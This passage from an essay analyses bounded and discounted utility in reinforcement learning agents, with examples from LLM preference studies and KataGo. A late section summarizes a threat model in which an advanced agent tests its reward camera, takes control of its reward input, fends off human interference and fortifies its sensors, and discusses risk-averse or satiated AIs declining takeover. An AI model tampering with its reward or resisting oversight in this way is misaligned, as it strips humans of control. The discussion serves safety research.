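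For quantities of a good, such as a number of lives saved, they fitted the curve

U(N) = a ln N + b,

in which each doubling of N adds the same amount of utility. The curve often fitted very well, and they dropped goods for which the mean squared error was above 0.05. From these curves they estimated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

The paper acknowledges that its questions don't specify a starting point. A model that believes cancer has already been cured might place little value on news of a cure. This could also affect questions about lives saved, because the basic prompt asks which state of the world the model would prefer without saying what happens to the people in the other option.

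### Time preferences

To measure discounting, Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 now and 0.5 to 30 times as much after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the later amount that was worth $1,000 now to the model. If that amount is $2,000, the discount weight is ½. GPT-4o's weights closely followed a hyperbolic curve, 1/(1 + kn) for a delay of n months, and fitted a geometric curve poorly. The hyperbolic fit improved with model capability. They excluded models whose answers gave no consistent curve from the main analysis.

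If this curve continued forever, its weights would sum to infinity, so capped monthly rewards could add up to more than any limit. But a curve that is hyperbolic for 60 months and geometric afterwards would fit the same answers, and its weights would have a finite sum.

The curve probably doesn't come from the discount factor used in training, which is usually 1 and applies to tokens, not to months described in a question. It more likely comes from human writing. In an example from *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), a model chose 17 cents in one week over 20 cents in four weeks, but switched to the later payment when the earlier one fell to 16 cents. When asked why, it described this as a common pattern and mentioned hyperbolic discounting. This explanation is weak evidence about the cause of the choice, but it shows that the model could reproduce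 the textbook account.

Other tests have found less orderly choices. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) varied the delay and the extra payment for waiting, and most models' fitted choices did not change steadily in the expected directions. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) therefore recommends checking whether a fitted discount curve is stable across contexts before using it to describe a model.

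### Whether the utilities guide behavior

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) replicated the basic result with seven newer models. Utilities fitted within four groups of outcomes (religions, animal species, countries and policies) predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. The researchers then tested whether the models would work harder for outcomes they ranked highly. Each model wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. The researchers told each model that a sponsor would fund an outcome from either the top or the bottom third of its ranking if its entry won. Three other language models judged the entries without seeing the outcomes.

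| Comparison | How often judges preferred the first version |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong request for effort against no such request | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear effect. A direct request for effort had a clear effect in 25 of the 28, so the models could write better and the judges could tell. The models also responded to harmful outcomes by producing worse work. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that consistent answers to choice questions don't show that a preference motivates a model elsewhere.

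Mazeika and colleagues had found more agreement between models' utilities and their answers to open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. But the models were still stating preferences in these answers, whereas the competition tested whether preferences affect other work.

*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' numerical judgments fit together. If a model estimates that someone would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, it should also estimate that $10 would compensate them for swapping the first item for the second. The paper found that no single utility function could faithfully summarize the answers. The judgments were about what a person would want, so they don't directly measure the model's own preferences,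 but their inconsistency is a reason for caution about the exact size of fitted utilities.

### Whether a fitted curve could show a bound

A bounded curve can fit the data on quantities almost as well as a logarithm, which has no upper limit. The logarithmic fits therefore don't show that language models trained on capped rewards have unbounded preferences. Suppose an experiment covers quantities from 1 to 1,000, and the logarithmic curve L rises from −1 to 1 over this range. The bounded alternative below is 2 × tanh(0.53 × L), where tanh is an S-shaped function that stays between −1 and 1.

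| Quantity | Logarithmic curve | Bounded curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −0.97 |
| 10 | −0.33 | −0.35 |
| 100 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 1 million | 3 | 1.84 |
| 1 trillion | 7 | 2.00 |

Within the tested range, the two curves differ by at most about 0.03, and their mean squared difference is below 0.001, far less than the error of 0.05 that Mazeika and colleagues allowed. Testing larger quantities would separate these two curves, but another curve could always level off beyond the new range.

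Mazeika and colleagues note that choices between guaranteed outcomes determine utility only up to a transformation that preserves the order of outcomes, and such a transformation can turn an unbounded function into a bounded one. The fitting method gets its scale from how consistently a model chooses, which may not match how it values risk. Testing for bounded utility in the decision theorist's sense therefore requires gambles. Mazeika and colleagues offered some, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and found that more capable models valued them closer to their expected utility. This supports reading the utilities as von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities for ordinary gambles, but it doesn't show how models value tiny chances of enormous prizes.

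A more direct test would offer a choice between saving 10 people for certain and a gamble with a 20% chance of saving N people and an 80% chance of saving one. An agent with the logarithmic curve would take the gamble if N was above 100,000, while an agent with the bounded curve would refuse for any N. If a model accepted, any upper bound on its utility would have to exceed the utility of saving one person by more than five times as much as the utility of saving 10 does.

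Refusals are harder to interpret. If the chance of the large prize were one in a thousand, even the agent with logarithmic utility would refuse unless N was above 10¹⁰⁰⁰. At those odds, agents with bounded and logarithmic utility would give the same answer for any number of people that could ever exist.

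## Which costs of bounded utility carry over to reinforcement learning

An agent that ranks gambles by a capped, discounted return has bounded utility, so objections to bounded utility should apply to it. Many of these objections come from *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023). The paper opens with a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years but works with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², then 1,000 years with probability 0.999³, and so on. Each swap looks like an improvement, but after 50,000 of them the chance that the ticket works is less than one in 10²¹.

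Someone who accepts every such swap is reckless (Beckstead and Thomas's word for fanatical). Someone who at some point refuses a tiny extra risk, however much larger the prize becomes, is timid. The only other option is to give up transitivity and hold that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is no better than the original.

Suppose each happy year is one step with the maximum reward of 1. An agent that doesn't discount accepts every swap. With a gamma of 0.99, the first five tickets are worth 1, 9.6, 63.3, 99.7 and 99.6, so the agent accepts three swaps and refuses the fourth. It accepts four swaps at a gamma of 0.999 and five at 0.9999.

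### Fanaticism

The main attraction of a bound is that it avoids fanatical preferences, which conflict with principles that are hard to give up. Beckstead and Thomas show how to build a gamble that a fanatical agent prefers to every prize the gamble can award. Kosonen describes how someone could exploit such an agent. Suppose it holds a ticket for a St. Petersburg game that pays one unit extra. Once it learns its prize, whatever that is, it will pay $100 to swap it for a new game. It foresees this, so it pays $50 in advance to rule out the swap, even though it could have kept its ticket for free by refusing both offers.

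A capped, discounted return avoids both problems because the value of a gamble lies between the returns of its best and worst outcomes, which are both finite.

The bound also makes an agent reject a gamble on a large total reward if the chance of winning is too small. An agent gives up a single sure reward of 1 now for a chance of an endless run, with a reward of 1 at every step starting now, only if that chance is above 1 − γ. This threshold is 1% at γ = 0.99 and 0.01% at γ = 0.9999. If the endless run starts 1,000 steps from now, its discounted value is only 0.004 at γ = 0.99, so the agent prefers the single reward even if the run is guaranteed. At γ = 0.9999, the delayed run is still worth about 9,000, and a chance of just over 0.011% is enough.

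Kosonen warns that a very high cap can still look fanatical, and the same applies to a gamma very close to 1. The industrial controller with hourly decisions and a gamma of 0.999998 would give up a sure hour of maximum reward for a slightly better than two-in-a-million chance of maximum reward forever.

In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) argues that a bound gives only narrow protection, because it covers choices between a sure thing and a long shot. Real decisions about small probabilities usually start from an uncertain situation. For example, one more vote slightly raises a candidate's already substantial chance of winning. Tarsney therefore compares two changes to an uncertain situation. One improves every possible outcome a little, and the other moves a small amount of probability from a bad outcome to a very good one. An agent is anti-fanatical in general if, for some improvement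 and some small probability, it always prefers the sure improvement to a shift of that size or less, whatever the two outcomes are.

Tarsney proves that if every outcome can be improved, such an agent has cyclic preferences or prefers a worse outcome to a better one. The proof is easiest to follow with an unrealistically large shift of one third. In this example, three states are equally likely, and a higher grade means a better outcome.

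| Prospect | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| After one change | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| After two changes | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| After three changes | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each change raises all three outcomes by one grade and then lowers one of them by four. The agent prefers each row to the one above it, because it gains a sure improvement and gives up only a one-third chance of something much better. But the last row is worse than the first in every state. For a shift of one in a million, the same argument takes a million changes.

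An agent with bounded utility avoids the contradiction by being fanatical in some of these cases. In Tarsney's example, someone expects humanity to avoid early extinction and have a very good future. If their utility is bounded, they may prefer a tiny reduction in extinction risk to saving a life for certain, because the saved life would most likely add to a world whose utility is already near the bound.

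The same thing can happen with a capped return. Suppose an endless run of maximum rewards has probability q, and the agent otherwise gets nothing. The agent can either guarantee itself a reward of 1 at this step or raise q. If the endless run happens anyway, this step's reward is already at the cap, so the guarantee adds only 1 − q on average. Raising q by p adds 100p. For raising q to be the better choice, p has to be above 1% when q is 0, but only above 0.01% when q is 99%.

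This depends on the cap limiting what the guaranteed reward can add. If the endless run starts at the next step instead, the guaranteed reward adds 1 whatever q is, and p always has to be above 1/99. Tarsney's theorem also assumes that no outcome is best, but a capped, discounted return does have a best outcome, which is an endless run of maximum rewards. Tarsney accepts that an agent with a best outcome can come close to general anti-fanaticism, but only because one possible "improvement" turns every outcome into the best one. This does little to help when the improvements are modest.

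### Timidity

With discount factor γ, a guaranteed run of N maximum rewards is worth 1 − γᴺ times as much as an endless run. The agent therefore refuses to trade the guaranteed run for a chance at an endless one if the probability of getting nothing is more than γᴺ.

| Gamma | Chance of an endless run that is as good as one sure reward | Largest risk worth taking to turn 500 sure steps into an endless run |
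|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 0.66% |
| 0.999 | 0.1% | 61% |
| 0.9999 | 0.01% | 95% |

Raising gamma makes the agent less timid and more willing to take long shots. At 0.99, it chooses 500 sure steps over a 99% chance of an endless run, and at 0.9999, it gives up the 500 sure steps for a 5% chance of an endless run. Many people would object to both choices.

Beckstead and Thomas describe several further consequences of timidity, and each has a counterpart in reinforcement learning. One is extreme risk aversion. Suppose a coin flip gives 10¹⁰ happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. If that many years is close enough to the bound, a timid agent won't accept one extra second of misery on tails in exchange for 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads. Similarly, with a gamma of 0.99 and a reward of 1 per good step, extending a run of 2,000 good steps forever adds only 0.00000019 to the return. If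 the run happens only on heads, the agent refuses the extension when it would lower the first reward on tails by more than that.

Timid agents also give odd weight to unlikely prizes. Suppose an agent has a 9.9% chance of a 2,000-step run and a 0.1% chance of a 1,000-step run. Shortening the 1,000-step run by one step lowers the agent's expected return by about 4.4 × 10⁻⁸. Making the 2,000-step run endless raises it by only 1.8 × 10⁻⁸, even though that run is 99 times as likely, so no extension of the longer run can make up for the lost step.

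The pattern reverses for bad outcomes. If every bad step gives a reward of −1, 500 certain bad steps are worth −99.3, while a 99% chance of endless bad steps is worth −99, so the agent prefers the risk of endless bad steps. Beckstead and Thomas find timidity about bad outcomes especially implausible, because extra years of a bad life don't seem to become less bad.

These drawbacks arise only when runs can last much longer than the agent's horizon. An agent with a gamma of 0.9999 that plays games of a few hundred steps does not encounter them.

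### Dependence on the past

If the total value of the world has a ceiling, the value of doing good now depends on how close the world already is to that ceiling. Beckstead and Thomas object that greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of people in extreme poverty can't be trivial just because things went well in remote galaxies long ago.

A discounted return doesn't have this problem, because it is a sum of rewards. After k steps, the return from the start equals E + γᵏG, where E is the discounted reward the agent has already earned and G is its return from now on. Every option has the same E and γᵏ, so the option with the highest expected G is best whatever E is. The same holds for rewards from uncertain events that the agent can't affect, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages.

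This may seem to contradict Beckstead and Thomas, who argue that timidity always makes an agent's choices depend on things it can't affect. Suppose an agent with a gamma of 0.99 has a 99% chance of 500 good steps. It can either make those 500 steps certain, or keep the 99% chance and make the run endless. The first option adds a 1% chance of 500 good steps and the second adds a 99% chance of endlessly many more, yet the agent prefers the first.

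If the agent cared equally about all steps, only the background chance of 500 steps could explain this preference. But a discounting agent has this preference because of timing. The extra 1% chance is worth 0.99, while the endless addition is worth 0.65 because it starts at step 501. Both values would be the same without the background chance, so discounting makes the preference depend on when rewards arrive instead of on the past. Beckstead and Thomas allow for this exception, since their argument assumes that goods keep their full value when they are far away.

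Kosonen describes an argument that uses independence from unaffected events to support fanaticism. Suppose that events elsewhere yield 0 with a probability of 0.28, and 1, 2 or 3 with a probability of 0.24 each. An agent can either add 1 for certain or choose an option that adds 4 if those events yield 0 and nothing otherwise. The table shows the probability of each total.

| Choice | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
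|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1 for certain | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Add 4 if events elsewhere yield 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.28 |

The gamble is better, because it moves 4% of the probability from a total of 1 to a total of 4. If events elsewhere shouldn't affect the choice, a 28% chance of 4 must also be better than a sure 1 when nothing happens elsewhere. With a longer list of totals, the argument implies that a chance p of a prize of n is better than a sure 1 whenever p is above 1/n. If totals have no upper limit, this is fanaticism. But if no total can exceed 100, the argument works only for chances above 1%, which is also the discounting agent's threshold at a gamma of 0.99.

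Kosonen also credits Jeffrey Russell, who examines this kind of argument in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (2021), with a result that counts against it. In cases involving St. Petersburg games, full independence from unaffected events contradicts the principle that a gamble is better if it gives higher chances of better outcomes. A capped, discounted return excludes such games, so it satisfies both principles as long as each outcome's quality is measured by its return.

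If the designer adds up the rewards and then applies a function that levels off, the agent's choices again depend on its past rewards. Suppose utility is x/(x + 100), where x is the undiscounted total. An agent that has earned nothing prefers a sure 50 to an even chance of 0 or 150, because the expected utilities are 0.33 and 0.30. An agent that has already earned 1,000 prefers the gamble, which has an expected utility of 0.9145, compared with 0.9130 for the sure 50. To choose well, the agent needs its running total to be part of the state.

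This agent also becomes more fanatical as it earns more. With no earnings, it prefers a sure gain of 1 to any prize whose probability is below 1/101. After it has earned 10,000, that threshold falls to about 1/10,000.

The exponential curve 1 − e^(−x/100) is an exception. Under this curve, past earnings multiply all remaining differences in utility by the same factor, so they don't change the ranking of later gambles.

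With bounded utility, the best choice can depend on unlikely possibilities about the past. In an example from Beckstead and Thomas, historians in a utopia can't rule out that earlier generations faked the records and that the past was terrible. Bounded utility can then favor helping a few people only if this conspiracy theory is true over helping everyone only if it is false. Similarly, suppose an agent with utility x/(x + 100) has records showing a total reward of 10,000, but there is a 0.1% chance that its true total is zero. It can choose either 5 more reward if the records are right or 1 more if they are wrong. It chooses the second option, which adds about twice as much expected utility. An agent that maximizes its expected total reward would choose the first.

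### KataGo's score utility

KataGo is a Go program that learned by playing against itself, and its designer gave it a utility function with a flattening curve. Most such programs care only about winning. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) explains that KataGo also tries to win by more points, which makes it more useful for analyzing human games and for playing with a handicap. A win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and a final lead of x points adds

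c × (2/π) × arctan((x − x₀)/b).

Here b is the board width, which is 19 at full size. In the main training run, c was 0.5 for the first two days and 0.4 afterwards. The rest of the expression stays between −1 and 1, so the total utility later in training lay between −1.4 and 1.4.

Before each search for a move, KataGo sets x₀ to the lead its network predicts, which keeps points near that lead valuable. If x₀ were always 0, one more point would be worth only about 3.5% as much when KataGo was 100 points ahead as in an even game.

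The utility deliberately flattens on both sides, which encourages KataGo to improve its score in simple, likely ways without giving too much weight to unlikely large gains or losses. If the program is certain to win either way, one sure extra point has higher utility than a chance below about 3% of gaining a larger lead, however large.

Recentring leaves KataGo without a fixed ranking of gambles over final scores. Suppose it is sure to win and has to choose between a final lead of 50 and an even chance of 20 or 90. The sure 50 has the higher score utility when the network predicts a lead of 20, but the gamble has the higher score utility when it predicts a lead of 50. A plan that looked best at one move can therefore look worse later, as with the agents whose discount weights change over time.

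### Insensitivity to numbers

On a utilitarian view, helping n people by the same amount is n times as good as helping one. A cap on each step's reward breaks this rule for people helped in the same step, but not for people helped in different steps, so the agent's choice can depend on how the designer divides events into steps.

Suppose a rescue robot gets a reward of 1 for each person it saves, capped at 1 per step. It can save one person for certain or take an even chance of saving 60. If the 60 people all reach safety in the same step, the gamble is worth 0.5, so the robot saves the one person. If they reach safety one per step, the gamble is worth about 22.6 with a discount factor of 0.99, so the robot takes it.

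The cap can also encourage delay. A courier gets a reward of only 1 for delivering 50 parcels at once but much more for delivering one per step, so it has a reason to make 49 customers wait. Clipping causes a different problem in Ms. Pac-Man, where the game fixes the number of points for each pellet or ghost.

A related problem follows from an argument by the philosopher Derek Parfit, which Tarsney recounts. Suppose there are a million people, and the reward at each step is the number of years of life the agent adds, capped at 1. At each step the agent can give one person an extra year or give everyone an extra minute. A million minutes is about 1.9 years, but the cap reduces the reward to 1, so the two choices are tied. Over a million steps, giving a year to a different person each time adds one year to everyone's life, while giving everyone a minute each time adds about 1.9 years. The second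 result is better for everyone, but the return is the same.

A designer who knows the largest possible number can avoid this by rescaling rewards instead of clipping them. If a courier never has more than 1,000 parcels, a reward of 0.001 per parcel keeps every step's reward between 0 and 1 and counts every parcel equally. Rescaling doesn't work if the number has no known limit.

### Time preference

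Within the cap, discounting gives each death the same weight however many there are, but it gives deaths in the far future little weight. With a yearly discount factor of 0.99, preventing one death now counts for more than preventing 23,000 deaths in 1,000 years.

Many philosophers and economists reject this kind of discounting for people's welfare. Henry Sidgwick argued in the 19th century that the date of someone's happiness makes no difference to its value, and in 1928 Frank Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments ethically indefensible. Beckstead and Thomas think that distance alone is no reason to discount the inherent value of the best kinds of lives.

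One reply is that the future might not happen. The Stern Review, a 2006 British government report on the economics of climate change, discounted future welfare by 0.1% a year, mainly because of the risk of human extinction. That risk justifies a discount without treating later people as less important. But a survival probability doesn't bound utility, so a designer who defends gamma in this way can't also use it to bound utility.

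Another reply is that weighting all times equally requires too much sacrifice from people living now. If investment is productive and the future is long enough, almost any present sacrifice is worth making to benefit later generations. Hutter's lazy agent, which works forever and never takes its holiday, is an extreme case. Kenneth Arrow accepted that morality is impartial between generations but argued that people may reasonably give extra weight to themselves and those close to them.

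Complete impartiality about timing also leads to a contradiction over endless runs. Suppose one courier earns 1 at every even step and 0 at every odd step, and another earns the same plus an extra 1 at step 1. Both receive infinitely many 1s and 0s, so one sequence is a rearrangement of the other. If timing makes no difference, they are equally good. But the second courier does better at step 1 and never does worse. Anyone who thinks that every reward counts has to give some weight to order, although this doesn't justify a preference as strong as a gamma of 0.99.

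How serious this problem is depends on what the rewards represent. Discounting points in a video game wrongs nobody, but there is a serious objection to discounting when rewards measure welfare and the system's actions have effects beyond its horizon.

### An arbitrary ceiling

A bound on the value of lives has to be set at some number, and it is hard to see what could make any particular number right. Tarsney considers a utility function that reaches its maximum at a trillion people living long, happy lives. Further improvements would then count for nothing in decisions under risk, which Tarsney doesn't find at all plausible.

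A discounted return is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the maximum reward, so choosing this ceiling means choosing a time scale. Hutter objects to geometric discounting because it requires this choice. The designer also has to decide what earns the maximum reward. Together, these choices determine the probability threshold below which the agent refuses long shots. Beckstead and Thomas similarly object to theories that ignore probabilities below a threshold, because no threshold excludes all and only the objectionable long shots.

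Some tasks have an obvious maximum reward or discount rate. In chess, nothing is better than winning, so a win can receive the maximum reward. A firm can take its discount rate from the interest it could earn. For a general-purpose agent, neither choice is as obvious.

### Securing reward near the ceiling

An agent that already receives the maximum reward can still gain by making that reward more certain, so bounding its utility does not guarantee that it will stop acting.

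Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would try to control how it receives reward. Cohen explains the argument in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a podcast interview. Suppose a box displays a number between 0 and 1 that accurately measures how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The argument then goes as follows:

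1. The agent's experience fits two explanations equally well. Its reward could depend on the number on the box or on the number that the camera sees.
2. If a test is cheap, the agent should run it, for example by holding a piece of paper with another number in front of the camera.
3. The test shows that the reward follows the camera.
4. The best plan is then to control what the camera sees and to stop anyone from interfering.

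Each step depends on assumptions. Cohen thinks, for example, that a chess program wouldn't consider the second explanation, because a world with a computer that someone could tamper with is much more complicated than the rules of chess. The argument also assumes that the agent can overcome human resistance.

A cap on reward doesn't stop the agent at step 4. In Cohen's example, an agent that can raise its chance of maximum reward for the next million years from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷ will do so. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes the result as an ever more secure fortress around the agent's sensors, defended even against the remote possibility of a comet. The energy the agent spends on this can't be used to grow food.

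With a capped, discounted return and a gamma of 0.99, the same improvement in the chance of an endless run adds only 0.00009 to the expected return. An agent with no better option would still pursue it. If building the defenses meant losing 0.001 in reward, that agent wouldn't build them, but an agent with a gamma of 0.9999 would, because it gains 0.009. A designer could therefore try to discourage the agent by penalizing its energy use. But if the penalty reaches the agent through an input that it controls, the agent can remove the penalty too.

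Cohen agrees that a sufficiently short-sighted agent shouldn't behave this way, since experiments would take up too much of the time it cares about. An agent that is almost certain of maximum reward also has a reason for caution, because an untried action, such as altering its own computer, could easily make things worse.

Turner objects that trained agents needn't value reward at all, which, if correct, would undercut the whole argument. Cohen replies that an agent that has to succeed at one unfamiliar video game after another must treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence of what it should achieve. The agent can then interfere with that observation, whether or not it is called reward. This reply is persuasive for agents that learn new goals as they go, but weaker for a system that does one familiar task.

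A different response is to give the agent a target to reach instead of a quantity to maximize. In an example from *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, an agent with a target of 9 paperclips in expectation is satisfied once it is 90% sure that it has made 10, whereas an agent that maximizes a bounded utility function would keep recounting them. The essay objects that an agent with a target could still turn itself into a maximizer, since the target doesn't forbid this and it is one way to reach the target.

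Others see diminishing returns as a way to make agents easier to bargain with. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* proposes training AIs to prefer, say, a sure $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. Such an AI would accept a modest, reliable payment instead of attempting a risky takeover. A capped, discounted return makes an agent risk-averse about the length of a run, but not about the size of a reward at a single step.

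The bargain also depends on the takeover being risky. An agent with a guaranteed reward of 0.9 at every step would refuse a 50% chance of getting 1 at every step, but it would accept a 99% chance. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* notes a similar limit. It recommends giving AIs things they want that are easy to provide, such as a high score from a grader, but warns that this won't keep AIs safe once they are vastly more powerful than people.

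*Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, from If Anyone Builds It, objects that an AI is likely to have many preferences, and that one insatiable preference is enough to make the whole set insatiable. The same is true of returns, because adding a term with no upper limit to a bounded return gives a sum with no upper limit.

### Devices and costs

The table assumes that the agent maximizes the expected value of the quantity in the left column. "Long shots" means the probability above which an agent gives up one sure unit for the best possible prize, starting now.

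| Device | Long shots | Timidity | Dependence on past rewards | Insensitivity to numbers | Time preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capped rewards, no discount or time limit | Any probability, if the run is long enough | No | No | Within a step | No |
| Capped rewards, fixed gamma | Above 1 − γ | Yes, for long runs | No | Within a step and in the far future | Yes |
| Capped rewards, limit of H steps | Above 1/H at the start | Yes, when the sure run is close to H steps | No | Within a step and after step H | Only at the limit |
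| Capped rewards, quadratic discount | Above about 1/k at step k | Yes, but less as the agent ages | No, but its age matters | Within a step and in the far future | Yes, but weaker with age |
| x/(x + 100), applied to the undiscounted total x | Above 1/(E + 101) after earning E | Yes, near the ceiling | Yes | Grows with the total | No |
| KataGo's score utility, when a win is certain | Above about 3% | Yes, for large leads | The predicted score shifts the curve | For leads far from the predicted score | No |
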